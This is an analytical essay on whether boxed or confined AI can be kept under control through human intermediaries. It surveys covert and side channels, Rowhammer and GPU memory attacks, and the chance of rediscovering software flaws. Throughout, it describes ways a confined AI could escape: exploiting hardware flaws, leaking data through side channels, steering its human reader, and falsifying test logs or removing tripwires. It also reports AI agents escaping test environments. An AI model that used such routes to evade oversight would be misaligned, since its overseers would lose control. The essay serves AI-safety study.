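# Bounded AI, undiscovered security loopholes, and control schemes that rely on human intermediaries

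## The argument and its terms

AI confinement means running an AI system under restrictions on what it can reach and whom it can affect. Researchers have proposed it mainly as a way to get useful work out of a powerful AI before anyone knows whether its goals are safe. In the simplest version, the AI runs on a computer with no network connection and answers typed questions. A person reads each answer and decides whether to follow the advice, check it, ask again or throw it away. The AI has no robot arm, email account or money, so the designers expect it to affect the world only through that person.

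Critics of AI confinement argue that control schemes relying on human intermediaries contain undiscovered loopholes, that an AI need not be all-knowing to find some of them, and that the intermediary does not make up for them. Their argument draws on computer security, psychology and claims about how AI systems behave, and each part needs its own evidence.

### The parts of the scheme

Suppose a laboratory uses this arrangement to look for a new battery material. The isolated computer, with its restricted inputs and outputs, is a *box*. The AI is an *oracle* because its designers allow it only to answer questions. The chemist who reads the answers is the *human intermediary*, the person the AI's outputs must pass through before they affect the world. The screen is an *output channel*, which is any path the designers intend a confined AI to use to send information out. Together these make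 up a *control scheme*, an arrangement meant to keep an AI's effects within limits even if its goals are wrong.

The last clause of that definition matters because a control scheme that works only when the AI happens to be well disposed adds nothing. *On Controllability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2020) describes a common division of safety methods into two groups. Capability control, which includes control schemes, limits what a system can do through restricted environments, off-switches and tripwires (monitors that shut the system down when something looks wrong). Motivational control tries to build a system that is not motivated to do harm.

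Now suppose that the program displaying the AI's answers mishandles certain image files, so that a specially built image would make the chemist's computer run commands. That flaw is a *vulnerability*: a flaw in a system that someone could use to break its security. It exists whether or not anyone knows about it. An image that actually makes the computer run commands is an *exploit*, a working use of the vulnerability. Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy (2016), in *The AGI Containment Problem*, give this very case. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, an AI with roughly human ability across most mental tasks.)

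A *side channel* is any unintended physical or timing effect that carries information out of a system, and it does not require a malfunction. For example, a computer's power use and radio noise change with the work it is doing, so the pattern of its work can carry information to anyone who measures them. The chemist can also be a way out, even when every machine works as designed, if she builds what the AI describes and it does something she did not foresee.

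A control scheme can fail even if the AI never escapes. Babcock and colleagues also want a container to protect the log files, keep the AI from removing its tripwires, and let operators restore the hardware to a clean state after each test. If an AI stayed inside the machine but falsified its test records, people might later approve its release. Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy (2017) returned to the point a year later in *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment*, observing that physically disconnecting a computer from the internet does not protect the integrity of the tests or the monitoring.

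### What "bounded" rules out and leaves open

Some versions of the argument assume an AI so capable that its limits hardly matter. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) lists one, the "Universal Exploitability Premise", among the views it contrasts with its own. This premise holds that every sufficiently complex system contains a flaw that leads to mission-critical authority, and that a superintelligent agent will find it. An ideal reasoner, who knows every relevant fact and draws every consequence at once, would already know of any such flaw.

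A *bounded AI*, like every real machine, has finite knowledge, computing power and time. It has to search for flaws, and it can overlook them, run out of time, or try something that fails and exposes it. Unlike an argument about an ideal reasoner, an argument about bounded AI therefore has to explain why the search would succeed.

A bounded AI may still be better than people at some things. In *Cognitive uncontainability*, Yudkowsky (2015) observes that a novice playing a strong chess program cannot imagine everything it might do on the board, but can easily predict its behavior in the wider world, since it will never reach out and upset the board. Babcock and colleagues make a similar point with Deep Blue, the IBM computer that was superhuman at chess but no match for a person at tic-tac-toe. They also match abilities from a list by the philosopher Nick Bostrom to ways out of a box. An AI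 good at planning and hacking might use software vulnerabilities, one with strong technological ability might also find surprising side channels, and one good at social manipulation might work on the staff. An AI that reads code superbly but argues badly threatens the laboratory's software more than its chemist, so a single overall level of intelligence is a poor guide to the danger.

Limits on knowledge are harder to judge. The operators of a box control everything the AI learns from, which Babcock and colleagues count as an advantage that ordinary computer security lacks. How much protection this gives depends on how much an AI could infer from very little data. They cite Yudkowsky's speculation that a superintelligent mind could work out a great deal about the world from a tiny amount of data, and the opposing argument by Dileep George, cofounder of the AI company Vicarious, that learning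 requires long and gradual observation. Babcock and colleagues proposed looking for upper and lower bounds on an AI's ability to find particular types of vulnerability, given its intelligence and how much it has been able to learn.

The simplest systems are easy to control. Yampolskiy notes that people can check a fixed tic-tac-toe program line by line and control it completely. But the dispute over boxing AI is about systems whose answers people want because they could not easily have produced them themselves.

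### From confined programs to confined AI

Computer scientists first met the problem with ordinary programs. Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, considered a customer who runs someone else's program on private data. The program has to use the data, but the customer wants to be sure that it cannot pass them to the program's owner. Lampson called constraining a program like this the confinement problem, and he listed both obvious and obscure ways the data could leak. The program could write the data into a file in its owner's directory. It could encode them in the bill, which the owner has to see. It could also vary how heavily it used the machine, so that another program running at the same time could read a message from the changes in performance.

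Lampson sorted these leaks into storage, legitimate channels such as the bill, and covert channels, which nobody intended to carry information. Shmatikov's lecture slides in *0x1A Great Papers in Computer Security* add power consumption and timing as examples of covert channels. A timing channel conveys its message through when something happens.

Total isolation would stop the leaks, but Lampson judged it impractical because a program can leak information even through routine requests to the operating system. The operating system therefore had to be trustworthy, and its designers had to list every channel and block each one. For covert channels, the system would force the program's visible behavior to match a pattern the customer had specified, slowing the program if necessary. An easier option was to allow a limited amount of leakage. Lampson thought the number of channels was surprisingly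 large but finite, and he argued that designers could list and block them all. But he doubted that any rigorous method could identify every channel in even a moderately complex system, and for the sake of argument he treated his own examples as a complete list. Much of the later dispute over boxed AI concerns this assumption of completeness.

He set aside a second danger, that the program might not do what its seller had promised. He saw no general technical remedy for this short of certifying the program, but he noted that bad outputs would at least leave the customer with evidence. With an oracle, this danger becomes central. The chemist's whole purpose is to act on the output, and if she cannot check the answer, she may have no evidence that anything is wrong until after she has acted.

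In 2002 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher on AI risk, responded to the suggestion that programmers could keep an AI in sealed hardware, with a single communications channel to themselves, until they were convinced it was safe. He argued that securing the hardware would not help, because a smarter-than-human AI would persuade somebody to let it out. When people answered that they could always refuse, he offered them a role-playing contest over text chat, the "AI-box experiment", whose results he called anecdotal. In a mailing-list message that July, he explained that he wanted to refute people who could not imagine any words that would change their minds.

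In 2010, the philosopher David Chalmers considered how to confine AI while discussing the "singularity", a hypothetical runaway growth in machine intelligence. Ideally, he thought, the singularity would be "leakproof". People would create advanced AI inside a simulated world from which nothing could leak, study it there, and give it access to the real world only if it turned out to be benign. Chalmers concluded that a truly leakproof system is impossible, or at least pointless. To be useful, the AI must affect people in some way. They must at least observe it, and observing it already lets information out. The observers can also open the system, and an AI that understood human psychology could work out what would lead them to do so.

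For that reason Chalmers wanted to stop information from leaking in as well as out, though he suspected that a capable enough AI would find traces of its designers in the simulated world itself. He thought confining a superintelligence was almost certainly hopeless. With early systems, including some that exceeded human ability, he thought it reasonable to expect at least an initial period in which people could watch them without handing over control. Many bounded AIs would fall into this second group.

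Over the next few years researchers turned these remarks into a technical problem. In *Leakproofing the singularity*, Yampolskiy (2011) responded to Chalmers by defining an "Artificial Intelligence Confinement Problem" and proposing a protocol for more secure confinement, which he claimed only might delay harm. In *Thinking inside the box*, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) found that oracles might be safer than unrestricted AI but could still be dangerous. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) still cites them for the point that isolating an oracle gives little assurance if its goals conflict with its users' goals.

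Babcock and colleagues searched the public database of known software flaws for the main products for sandboxing (restricting what a program can access) and virtualization (running a simulated computer inside a real one). Critical vulnerabilities had been discovered within the previous two years in every major product they checked. They still thought containment was worth building as a tool for testing and developing AI until researchers had something more robust.

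*Can developers just keep the AI in a box?*, an undated web page written partly in Yudkowsky's own voice, calls the old idea of boxing "quaint" because AI companies now connect their systems to the internet, let them run code and give them access to users' email. It also contends that boxing would fail even if companies went back to it.

### The four premises

Published versions of the argument often run several claims together. *Why They Disagree* (2025), which breaks a dispute between Yudkowsky and a critic into numbered propositions, records one of them as the claim that security systems have human and machine holes which a sufficiently intelligent AI could exploit. That sentence covers what exists, what an AI could find and what people would fail to stop. Separated out, and restated for a bounded AI, the argument has four premises:

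1. Control schemes that people actually build have routes around their limits that the designers did not list.
2. A bounded but capable AI would find some of these routes.
3. Human intermediaries do not close the routes, and may themselves be one.
4. The AI would use what it found.

If all four premises are true, a control scheme of this kind cannot be relied on when the AI's goals are wrong, which is the case it exists for. The premises must all be true of the same AI and the same route. A flaw does no harm if the AI never finds it, or if the AI finds it but the chemist blocks it. If each premise has a 90 percent chance of being true, assuming the ones before it are, the chance that all four are true is about 66 percent.

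Premise 1 fails if designers can list every route. Lampson's remedy of blocking each one would then work, and extra intelligence would gain the AI nothing, just as it gains nothing in tic-tac-toe against an opponent who makes no mistakes. But the list would have to cover what the AI could achieve through each channel as well as the channels themselves. Designers know that answers pass through the output channel, but they may not know everything an answer could lead a chemist to do. An AI might even have strategies that people wouldn't expect to work if shown them, because those people lack the background facts. This is known in the literature as *strong uncontainability*.

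If the routes exist but the AI cannot find them, premise 2 fails and the scheme holds in practice. It is then safe only for a particular AI with a certain amount of knowledge and computing time, so the operators have to estimate again whether the AI can find the routes whenever they install a better model or let the old one run for longer. This is hard to estimate because, as Babcock and colleagues point out, the tests that would show whether testing is safe may not be safe to run.

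If premise 3 failed, good intermediaries would narrow the argument to its technical routes but would not refute it. A vigilant chemist can reject a harmful answer, but she has no chance to judge a side channel or an exploit that takes effect before anything appears on her screen. Conversely, a person who acts as a route can defeat the scheme even if the box is perfect. *Can developers just keep the AI in a box?* imagines an AI that may talk only to one person, Alice, who is supposed to produce miraculous technology with its help. To do so, she must carry out many steps that she does not fully understand, and the AI can then act in the world through her. This can happen without anyone manipulating her, because she is asking for help that goes beyond her own understanding.

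Finally, an AI might find a flaw and either leave it alone or report it. No harm would follow, but people would be depending on the AI's motivation for their safety, and they built the control scheme for cases where that motivation is bad.

Premise 4 does not require malice or a desire for freedom. Babcock and colleagues describe an AI trained only to get a high score at Super Mario Brothers. Bugs in the game would be as much a part of its world as electricity is of ours. Human players have already used such bugs to run their own code inside the game, and an AI that did the same might find that it could score even higher by breaking into the computer outside the game. Babcock and colleagues expect many kinds of goals, though not all, to favor taking control of the test environment. An AI also wouldn't have to act this way every time, because even rare behavior has many chances to occur in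 a scheme that handles thousands of questions.

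## Can designers list every way out?

Lampson thought that designers could list every channel out of a confined program and block each one. According to premise 1, they cannot do this for the control schemes that people actually build. People can check every possible move if the AI acts in a simple enough setting, but in a complicated one they have to hope they have thought of all the moves that matter.

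### Rich domains

A *rich domain* is a setting with so many interacting causes that nobody can list all its possible strategies. *Rich domain*, a short reference page on AI alignment, defines the term by two conditions. The domain's strategies are too numerous and irregular for people to search through all of the best ones, and what people know about how the domain works does not let them easily put any event or goal firmly out of reach. Richness comes in degrees and depends on the intelligence of whoever is searching.

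It is hard to find a setting that is certainly not rich, so Yudkowsky imagines one in *Logical game*. In a "logical" game, the universe consists only of the board and two players, and the rules of the game are the laws of physics. Logical tic-tac-toe is certainly narrow, because players can fill the nine squares in at most 362,880 different orders, which a computer can check in moments.

In logical chess, nobody can search all the strategies, so a strong program finds moves that people miss. But the rules set firm limits on what can happen. A player with only a king and a bishop cannot checkmate a lone king, however intelligent that player is. Yudkowsky therefore does not count logical chess as rich. *What is Vinge's principle?*, an explainer on AI safety, joins the two conditions with "or" instead of "and", so it gives chess as an example of a rich domain.

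The stricter definition is more useful for control schemes. Designers can accept an AI that outplays them if they know the worst possible outcome, which in a logical chess game is a loss. Similarly, the operators of a perfect box could not predict what the AI would do inside it, but they would know that none of it reached the outside.

Chess in the real world has no such limits. A player could annoy the opponent, offer a bribe of candy, drug a drink or move the pieces while the opponent looks away. Even tic-tac-toe stops being narrow once a real computer plays it, because a computer is a physical object that affects its surroundings. Yudkowsky imagines a tic-tac-toe program that uses its transistors as a radio, reaches the internet and pays a bystander to punch its human opponent. *Rich domain* describes a real experiment in which an evolutionary algorithm, a program that improves designs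 through variation and selection, was set to design a clock circuit and produced one that worked as a radio.

However, not every physical effect is a way out. A pebble thrown on Earth pulls very slightly on the Moon, but as far as anyone can tell, no thrower could use this to achieve anything there. Designers can safely leave an effect off their list if it is too weak or too noisy for anyone to use. But they have to judge each effect separately, and they can only judge effects they have thought of.

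### Strategies that people would not recognize

In strong uncontainability, people lack the facts to see why a strategy would work. The standard example is a 10th-century observer who has to guess how people in the 20th century cool their houses. The observer might suggest building somewhere colder or leading a stream through the living room, but would not think of an air conditioner. Even with an exact drawing of one, the observer would have no reason to expect it to cool anything until somebody explained how pressure affects temperature and how electricity can drive a compressor.

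This is different from losing to someone who thinks faster. Anyone who could predict every move of the chess computer Deep Blue could play at least as well by making those moves, so a weaker player cannot predict them all. But the moves depend only on rules the weaker player already knows, so with enough time that player could work through the replies and see why a move wins. The 10th-century observer could study the drawing for a lifetime and learn nothing from it without experiments that revealed the missing facts. A good test for strong uncontainability is therefore whether more time to think would have been enough to understand why the strategy works.

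In logical tic-tac-toe, no agent can surprise a competent player. In logical chess, an agent can out-think people, but it cannot be strongly uncontainable, because the rules contain every relevant fact. In real-world chess, an agent could be strongly uncontainable, though most ways of cheating do not require it. For example, anyone who saw a player bribing the referee would understand why it might work.

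Designers can therefore miss a route they would have recognized immediately if someone had mentioned it. Yudkowsky observes that even an AI that is less competent than people overall could be unpredictable if it searched a part of a rich domain that people handle badly. He thinks most anecdotes about algorithms doing surprising things can be understood this way. Premise 1 can thus be true of a bounded AI's box even if strong uncontainability never occurs.

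### How much could people be missing?

Those who expect strong uncontainability point to how little people know about certain domains, especially human psychology. It is complicated, nobody has mapped all the ways of influencing it, and the tricks found so far often came as a surprise. They also argue that people in the 10th century could not have anticipated the 20th, even though people in both centuries had the same biology. Earlier generations were often wrongly confident that they understood the world, so, on this view, it would be odd if the present one were the first to know the true laws of nature.

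The historical argument is weaker for a bounded AI than for the distant superintelligence that the argument's proponents usually have in mind. The air conditioner came after centuries of experiments by a great many people. An AI that has learned its physics from human writing starts with the same facts as its operators, and inside a box it has few instruments for discovering new ones. It may still combine known facts in ways nobody has tried.

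But some domains seem well understood. Chemists have observed the rules of chemistry with great precision and know how those rules arise from the behavior of molecules, so they can be confident that no agent, however intelligent, will turn lead into gold with ordinary non-radioactive reagents. They do not need to list every possible recipe, because the limit applies to all of them.

A more speculative objection uses the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why people see no sign of other civilizations in such a large, old universe. If undiscovered physics allowed travel faster than light, other civilizations could have spread more easily, and their absence would be even harder to explain. Their absence is therefore weak evidence that even the most powerful agents face some of the limits physicists believe in. It has little bearing on boxes, though, because astronomers on Earth couldn't tell whether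 a distant civilization knew how to leak a password from a sealed computer.

The chemistry argument is the better of the two, but to apply it to a box, designers would need a similar law about computers. There is no such law in physics, because a running computer always affects its surroundings through its power use, heat and radio noise. Designers can weaken these effects with shielding and filters, but they have to know which ones to weaken and by how much.

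Some proponents have put a number on the chance that people are missing something. An unfinished reference page restates the claim that almost all real-world domains are rich as a rule that people should assume at least a one-in-three chance that a superintelligence is cognitively uncontainable. The rule makes an exception for a superintelligence whose options are no more complicated than those of an oracle that only proves theorems.

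A track record could support a number like this. Researchers would collect many control schemes whose designers believed they had covered everything, wait some years and count how many turned out to have a way out they hadn't listed. No such record exists for superintelligence, and one for ordinary computers would depend heavily on what counted as a single scheme and how hard people had looked for flaws. The figure makes more sense as a burden of proof. If failure would be catastrophic, one in three and one in a hundred are both far too high to accept, so the exact value makes little difference. Such estimates are also loose. The companion page on strong uncontainability leaves open whether, under the best conditions, anyone could reasonably be nearer 20 percent or 80 percent confident of having contained an AI in a sandbox without rich output channels.

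The one-in-three rule is a considered judgment about superintelligence. Past failures of the kinds of machines people would use to confine a bounded AI are better evidence about those machines.

### Physics that designers overlooked

Premise 1 holds if the designers of a particular machine failed to think through the consequences of known physics. The circuit that became a radio is an example, since engineers had understood radio for a century. A route out of a box might also depend on undiscovered physics, but Premise 1 does not require that.

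Rowhammer, a flaw in ordinary computer memory, is a much more serious case. Most computers use DRAM as their main memory, which stores each bit as a small electric charge in its own cell. The charge leaks, so the chip has to recharge every cell many times a second. The cells lie in tightly packed rows, and using one row very frequently can drain charge from neighboring rows until some of their bits flip.

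Nearly all software relies on the rule that a location in memory keeps its contents until something writes to it. Rowhammer breaks this rule, so a program can change data it has no permission to touch, even if the operating system contains no mistakes. *FLIPPYRAM* (Heckel, Fiedler and colleagues, 2026) reports that the first study, published in 2014, found the effect in 110 of 129 memory modules. A year later, according to *Thunderhammer* (2025), Seaborn and Dullien showed that a program could use it to gain control of a computer's operating system and escape a sandbox.

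The engineers who designed these chips knew that charge leaks, which is why the chips recharge their cells. The makers of operating systems and sandboxes had not allowed for the possibility that an ordinary program could cause leakage on purpose and exploit it. Still, the line between unknown and overlooked physics is not perfectly sharp. *Demystifying DRAM Read Disturbance* (2026) deals with a remaining gap between experimental measurements and the predictions of memory cell models. The underlying laws are familiar, but researchers do not yet fully understand how they operate in these chips.

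### The 2022 dispute over practicality

A forum exchange in June 2022 remains one of the most detailed arguments in the AI safety literature about whether a flaw like this matters outside a laboratory. It began in the comments on Critch's *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (2022), a post about how the combined work of many institutions might make the world safer from AI. Critch's example was an "AI immune system", which would include a far more secure internet and devices that shut down any computers that seemed to be running rogue AI. Yudkowsky asked what "way more secure" meant, and whether it covered hardware flaws such as Rowhammer that break the logical rules a chip is supposed to follow.

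An anonymous commenter, who described a career spent working on hardware and software systems, replied only to the point about hardware. The commenter thought that dozens of published hardware vulnerabilities existed mainly to lengthen researchers' lists of publications. Rowhammer, on this account, works only when many conditions hold at once:

- The attacker knows the exact hardware and software of the target, and knows which bits to flip.
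- The target runs the attacker's code, and lets it run without interruption for anything from minutes to days.
- The target does not check and repair its memory quickly enough to undo the damage.
- The target has no redundant hardware, such as three separate computers that compare their results.
- The target does not crash, although flipping bits more or less at random usually makes it crash.

Eight years after the discovery, dozens of researchers had reproduced the effect, but the practitioner knew of no real attack that had used it. The practitioner wrote that actual attackers still left infected USB drives where someone would pick them up. Engineers could already build effectively unhackable systems without superhuman AI. Such systems use special-purpose, redundant hardware, run only fixed code and accept very few kinds of input.

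Another participant accepted that someone could build a tic-tac-toe machine that nobody could hack without physically tampering with it. But a system that detects rogue AI would have to take in a lot of data from unsafe sources, process it in complicated ways and receive regular software updates. The participant doubted that anyone could make such a system unhackable, and the same doubt applies to most useful systems.

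The practitioner answered that a security analyst should ask what the attacker can control, and that neither complexity nor updates were the real problem. In the design that followed, exposed computers watched the dangerous traffic and reported to a central supervisor through a small device that could send only messages of a fixed form. An attacker who took over an exposed computer could send a false alarm but nothing else. The other participant conceded that a complicated system is not necessarily hackable, but still objected to the updates. Any update might contain a new bug or come from someone whose own computer had been hacked, and a detector that never received updates would fall behind the AI systems it was meant to detect.

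The practitioner also conceded that people who let an attacker run arbitrary code on their machine should expect to lose control of it, whatever software protections they add. An ordinary attacker has to get code onto the target first, but a boxed AI is already running there. An AI that can only answer questions has little direct influence over how the computer uses its memory. If the operators also let it write and run programs, as is now common, they give it the access that the practitioner said nobody should give an attacker. Long computing jobs would also give it uninterrupted time.

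An air gap keeps a computer off every network. The practitioner mentioned a paper in which researchers got an air-gapped computer to produce Wi-Fi signals, and considered this another result that was possible but impractical. Such a side channel can carry data out only if a receiver is close enough to pick up the signal. For a spy, the hardest step may be getting a program onto the isolated machine. A boxed AI is already on the machine, so its operators depend mainly on shielding it and keeping receivers away.

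The practitioner's unhackable machines are also far too small to run a large AI. Designers could put one between the AI's computer and the outside world to pass along only a few kinds of message, but the AI's computer would still be large, programmable and full of ordinary commercial parts.

### Which conditions have loosened

Researchers have published many new Rowhammer results since the exchange, and several of the practitioner's conditions protect less than they did in 2022.

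Attacks have undermined memory repair more than the other defenses. Many servers use error-correcting (ECC) memory, which stores extra bits so that it can fix a single flipped bit and detect some larger errors. People widely believed that this made high-end servers safe until *ECCploit* (2018), from the VUSec security group at Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam, described a way past it. *ECC.fail* (Kamadan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) then presented the first complete attack on Intel servers with DDR4, a newer generation of error-correcting memory. The attack flipped bits without crashing the machines and got a server to accept messages that the rightful key had not signed. This result also weakens the practitioner's point about crashes.

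Graphics processors (GPUs) matter more for AI because most large models run on them. *GPUHammer* (2025) reported the first bit flips in the memory of an Nvidia graphics card. Nvidia advised customers to switch on error correction, which stopped that attack and a stronger one, GPUBreach, according to a security notice from the research-computing consortium OSG (2026). In April 2026, two other teams independently showed how to take over an entire computer through its graphics card. Both attacks required a certain memory protection to be off, as it is by default (Schneier, *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips*, 2026). A third attack, announced a day later, worked even with that protection on.

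In August 2026, researchers at the University of Toronto published GPUThor, which defeated error correction on four Nvidia workstation cards, thirteen months after Nvidia had recommended it as the remedy for Rowhammer attacks. The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* (2026) points out that Nvidia's advice was correct for the attacks that existed at the time. The researchers think a complete fix will require new hardware.

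GPUThor has clear limits. In a day-long test on one card with error correction switched on, it caused eleven errors that the card detected but could not repair, and one that the card mishandled without reporting, according to The Hacker News' *New GPUThor Rowhammer Defeats ECC on NVIDIA RTX A6000* (2026). Each detected error stopped every job on the card until someone reset it, so an attentive operator would notice. The researchers also found no bit flips in HBM, the type of memory in most data-center AI chips. In *GPUThor*, written for the security company Kaspersky, Root (2026) describes the attack as only partly effective and groups it with "largely theoretical" attacks.

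Attacks have also become faster. The practitioner estimated minutes to days. DDR5, the current generation of main memory, at first seemed to resist Rowhammer well. *TFL* (2026), a paper about bit flips in language models, reports that the first successful DDR5 attack worked on only one of ten modules. It attributes this resistance to the defenses around the memory cells and says the cells themselves are no sturdier than before. In *Phoenix*, Marazzi, Razavi and colleagues (2026) got past those defenses on all fifteen DDR5 modules they tested. They gained full control of a computer with default settings in as little as 109 seconds. An attack on a graphics card took 1.1 minutes with GPUThor and would have taken 21.9 hours with the group's earlier methods.

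All fifteen modules in the *Phoenix* experiments came from one manufacturer. According to Kaspersky's *Phoenix*, that manufacturer's defense should be easy to fix in new products. The Hacker News' *RowHammer Attack* (2025) reports that the researchers expect memory already in use to remain vulnerable for many years because nobody can update it. However, recharging the cells three times as often stopped the attack on their test machines.

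Attackers still have trouble with hardware they do not know in advance. Heckel and colleagues measured this by giving volunteers a program that ran every step without an expert to adjust it. They collected 1,006 sets of results from 822 computers between December 2024 and June 2025. The program worked out the memory layout in fewer than half of cases and flipped bits on 93 of the computers, or about 11 percent. Earlier laboratory studies had found rates between 18 and 100 percent. A bit flip is only the first step towards taking over a machine, and several of the tools depended on a memory setting that ordinary programs usually cannot switch on.

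This supports the practitioner's view that laboratory results exaggerate the danger to a typical computer. But Heckel and colleagues consider a share of 10 to 20 percent large enough to interest real attackers, and think better tools might raise it to between 20 and 40 percent. They also suspect current methods underestimate the risk to DDR5.

The need to run code on the target has hardly changed. GPUThor requires a program on the graphics card. Heckel, Adamsky and Gruss (2025) mention in *Rowhammer in the wild* a new version for current DDR4 computers written in JavaScript, the programming language of web pages. That makes it easier to get the code onto someone's machine, but the machine still has to run it. *Thunderhammer* reports flipping bits from a device plugged into the computer, which requires physical access instead of a program on the target. None of these results involves redundant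 computers that compare their answers, so the practitioner's argument about those machines stands.

There is still no known case of a real Rowhammer attack either. The Russian news report *Безопасность за чужой счёт. AMD замедлила DDR5 ради защиты от гипотетической атаки* (Antipov, 2026) describes how, twelve years after Rowhammer's discovery, the chipmaker AMD slowed down DDR5 memory to protect against it even though no real incident had occurred. Criminals, spies and AI systems usually have easier options. The Next Web reports that AI agents escaped from two test environments in July and August 2026 without using any hardware flaw.

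### What Rowhammer adds to premise 1

The 2014 discovery is direct evidence for premise 1, because millions of computers had a route around their software protections that the designers had not listed. The later results are evidence of something slightly different, because by then everyone in the field knew about Rowhammer. The practitioner reasonably called most new papers of this kind remixes of old attacks, but the remixes worked against error correction, the defenses built into DDR4 and DDR5, and the settings that Nvidia recommended. Engineers had completed the first half of Lampson's remedy by listing the channel, but for more than a decade they repeatedly failed to block it.

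How far this generalizes depends on the machine. If the box is ordinary commercial hardware and the AI inside can run its own programs, it is unwise to assume that anyone has a complete list of the ways out. Designers can have much more confidence in a small device with fixed code and a few permitted messages, because they can come close to checking everything it can do. The practitioner was right that such devices exist, and a control scheme could make good use of them.

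Even a perfect device of this kind would limit only the form of the output. The chemist in the battery laboratory would still act on the answer in a rich domain, where neither she nor the designers have anything like the rule about lead and gold from which to work out what cannot happen.

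## Why a limited searcher can find what people miss

Premise 2 is that a bounded but capable AI would find some of the routes that designers leave open. Finding them can take surprisingly little intelligence. A simple searcher can do well if each attempt takes little effort and the result helps it choose the next one, especially if it looks in places that others have neglected.

Software companies already depend on simple searchers. In *fuzzing*, a tester feeds a program large numbers of generated inputs and watches for crashes. *Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) describes ClusterFuzz, a collection of programs that Google uses to feed junk data to its Chrome browser. ClusterFuzz finds serious vulnerabilities and even files the bug reports, without any understanding of what a browser is for.

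### How long a flaw survives

Suppose that a program contains a flaw, and that each look at the program has a probability p of catching it. A look might be an hour of reading, a test run or an attempted attack. A single look misses the flaw with probability 1 − p. If the looks are independent, the chance that the flaw survives N of them is

(1 − p)^N

If p, the chance that one look finds the flaw, is 0.001, the flaw has a 37 percent chance of going unfound after a thousand looks. If p is 0.01, that chance falls to about 0.004 percent, or one in 23,000. A searcher with p = 0.001 can get nearly the same result by looking 10,000 times. Repetition can therefore make up for a lack of skill, as long as each look takes little effort and p is not practically zero.

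Some flaws in a program are much harder to find than others. If half of a program's flaws have p = 0.01 and the other half have p = 0.00001, reviewers would catch almost all of the easy ones in a thousand looks but only about 1 percent of the hard ones, so nearly half of the flaws would survive. The average p is about 0.005, and a flaw with that value would have less than a 1 percent chance of surviving. *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea* (Rescorla, 2005) cites an earlier argument that testing a large system quickly brings diminishing returns once the most obvious bugs are gone. If testers stop finding flaws, they may have run out of only the kind they are good at finding.

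An attacker also has an easier job than a defender. Suppose that a program contains 100 flaws, that each look has a 0.001 chance of catching any particular one, and that any of them would let an attacker in. The attacker needs seven looks for an even chance of finding at least one flaw, while the defender needs about 5,000 for an even chance of finding all 100. Rescorla repeats the general point that a defender has to work much harder to prevent a single break-in than a dedicated attacker does to achieve one. But the example exaggerates the difference, because many real flaws are useless on their own and attackers often have to combine several.

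### Shared blind spots

The formula works only if the looks are independent. When two reviewers use the same checklist, the second mostly repeats the first one's work. The problem is worst when every reviewer has almost no chance of noticing some kind of flaw. If p is one in a million for all of them, the flaw has a 99.9 percent chance of going unnoticed after a thousand looks. A different kind of searcher with p = 0.01 for the same flaw would have an even chance of finding it after 69 looks, even if that searcher were worse than people at everything else.

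Rowhammer was a blind spot of this kind. A thousand more people checking operating systems for programming mistakes would not have found it, because the flaw was in the memory chips. The same reasoning applies to a chain of people with the same training who check an AI's answers.

A flaw's chance of being noticed can also change suddenly. Heartbleed was a vulnerability in OpenSSL, an encryption library that supported as much as two thirds of web traffic in 2014. It had been in the code for years when Neel Mehta of Google and the Finnish company Codenomicon independently found it within days of each other. If people had been finding the flaw at random about once every two or three years, the chance of a second discovery within a week of the first would have been under 1 percent. A change in how or where people searched seems more likely, although people remember this case partly because of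 the coincidence.

An AI that learned to look for flaws from human writing may have picked up human habits along with human knowledge, so it won't necessarily search differently from people. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a 2017 study by the American research organization RAND, similarly argues that even deeply buried flaws could be found repeatedly if many researchers hunt for them with the same techniques. It adds that researchers easily find the same buffer overflows (where a program writes past the end of its allotted memory), but tend to find different flaws in how programs handle file paths.

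### How often two people find the same flaw

Researchers have measured this overlap mainly because of a dispute about spying. Intelligence agencies sometimes keep a *zero-day*, a vulnerability unknown to the software's maker, to use against their targets. This leaves everyone else who runs the software exposed, and the danger is greater if others are likely to find the same flaw. Two studies in 2017 tried to estimate how likely that is.

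RAND obtained records from a private group that found vulnerabilities and built exploits for them. Some of the group's researchers had worked for governments, and many of its products went to governments. The records covered 207 exploits from 2002 to 2016, not counting 20 to 30 that were too sensitive to share. About 40 percent of the 207 relied on vulnerabilities that were public by the end of the study, including eight that the group had disclosed itself. But in a typical year, outsiders found and disclosed 5.76 percent of the vulnerabilities in the group's stock at the time, and in a typical 90-day period they found and disclosed 0.87 percent.

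The exploits lasted 6.9 years on average before somebody disclosed the vulnerability. A quarter lasted a year and a half or less, and another quarter lasted at least nine and a half years. RAND found that a constant risk of discovery fitted these lifetimes well, as in the survival formula, with years in place of looks. But a constant risk and an average life of 6.9 years imply that outsiders find about 13 percent of the flaws each year, more than twice RAND's headline figure. Part of the difference arises because the headline figure is the median over many one-year periods and includes two groups that RAND left out of the average life: exploits of uncertain status, and exploits that stopped working when programmers rewrote the code without noticing the flaw.

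In RAND's data, exploits for open-source code lasted an estimated 6.5 years, compared with 6.9 years for closed code. This gives little support to the idea that letting more people inspect a program exposes its flaws sooner, though the sample was too small to rule out a real difference in either direction.

Herr and colleagues measured a different kind of overlap, the share of vulnerabilities that at least two separate parties had reported. They collected 2,679 vulnerabilities in Chrome, Firefox, Android and OpenSSL, nearly all of high or critical severity, and found that 340 of them, or 12.7 percent, met this criterion. The rate was 3.5 percent for OpenSSL, 10.8 percent for Chrome, 14.0 percent for Firefox and 21.9 percent for Android.

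These figures are corrected; the rates for Chrome and Firefox were about three percentage points higher in the first version of the study. Herr and colleagues had relied on the duplicate labels in Chrome's bug database, but some of those duplicates came from one person reporting a bug twice or from ClusterFuzz finding it twice. They then checked the records by hand. They also dropped a calculation suggesting that rediscovery of the U.S. government's secret vulnerabilities might account for up to a third of the zero-days detected in use each year. Too little is public about what the government holds to support such an estimate.

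Even the corrected rates could be too low or too high. People have little reason to report a flaw once a fix is public, so the count misses most later discoveries. Companies and volunteers also keep incomplete records. For example, OpenSSL's list credits only one of Heartbleed's two discoverers. But the rates could be too high if some of the discoveries were not independent. Security researchers notice when a colleague keeps finding flaws in a product, and they start looking there too.

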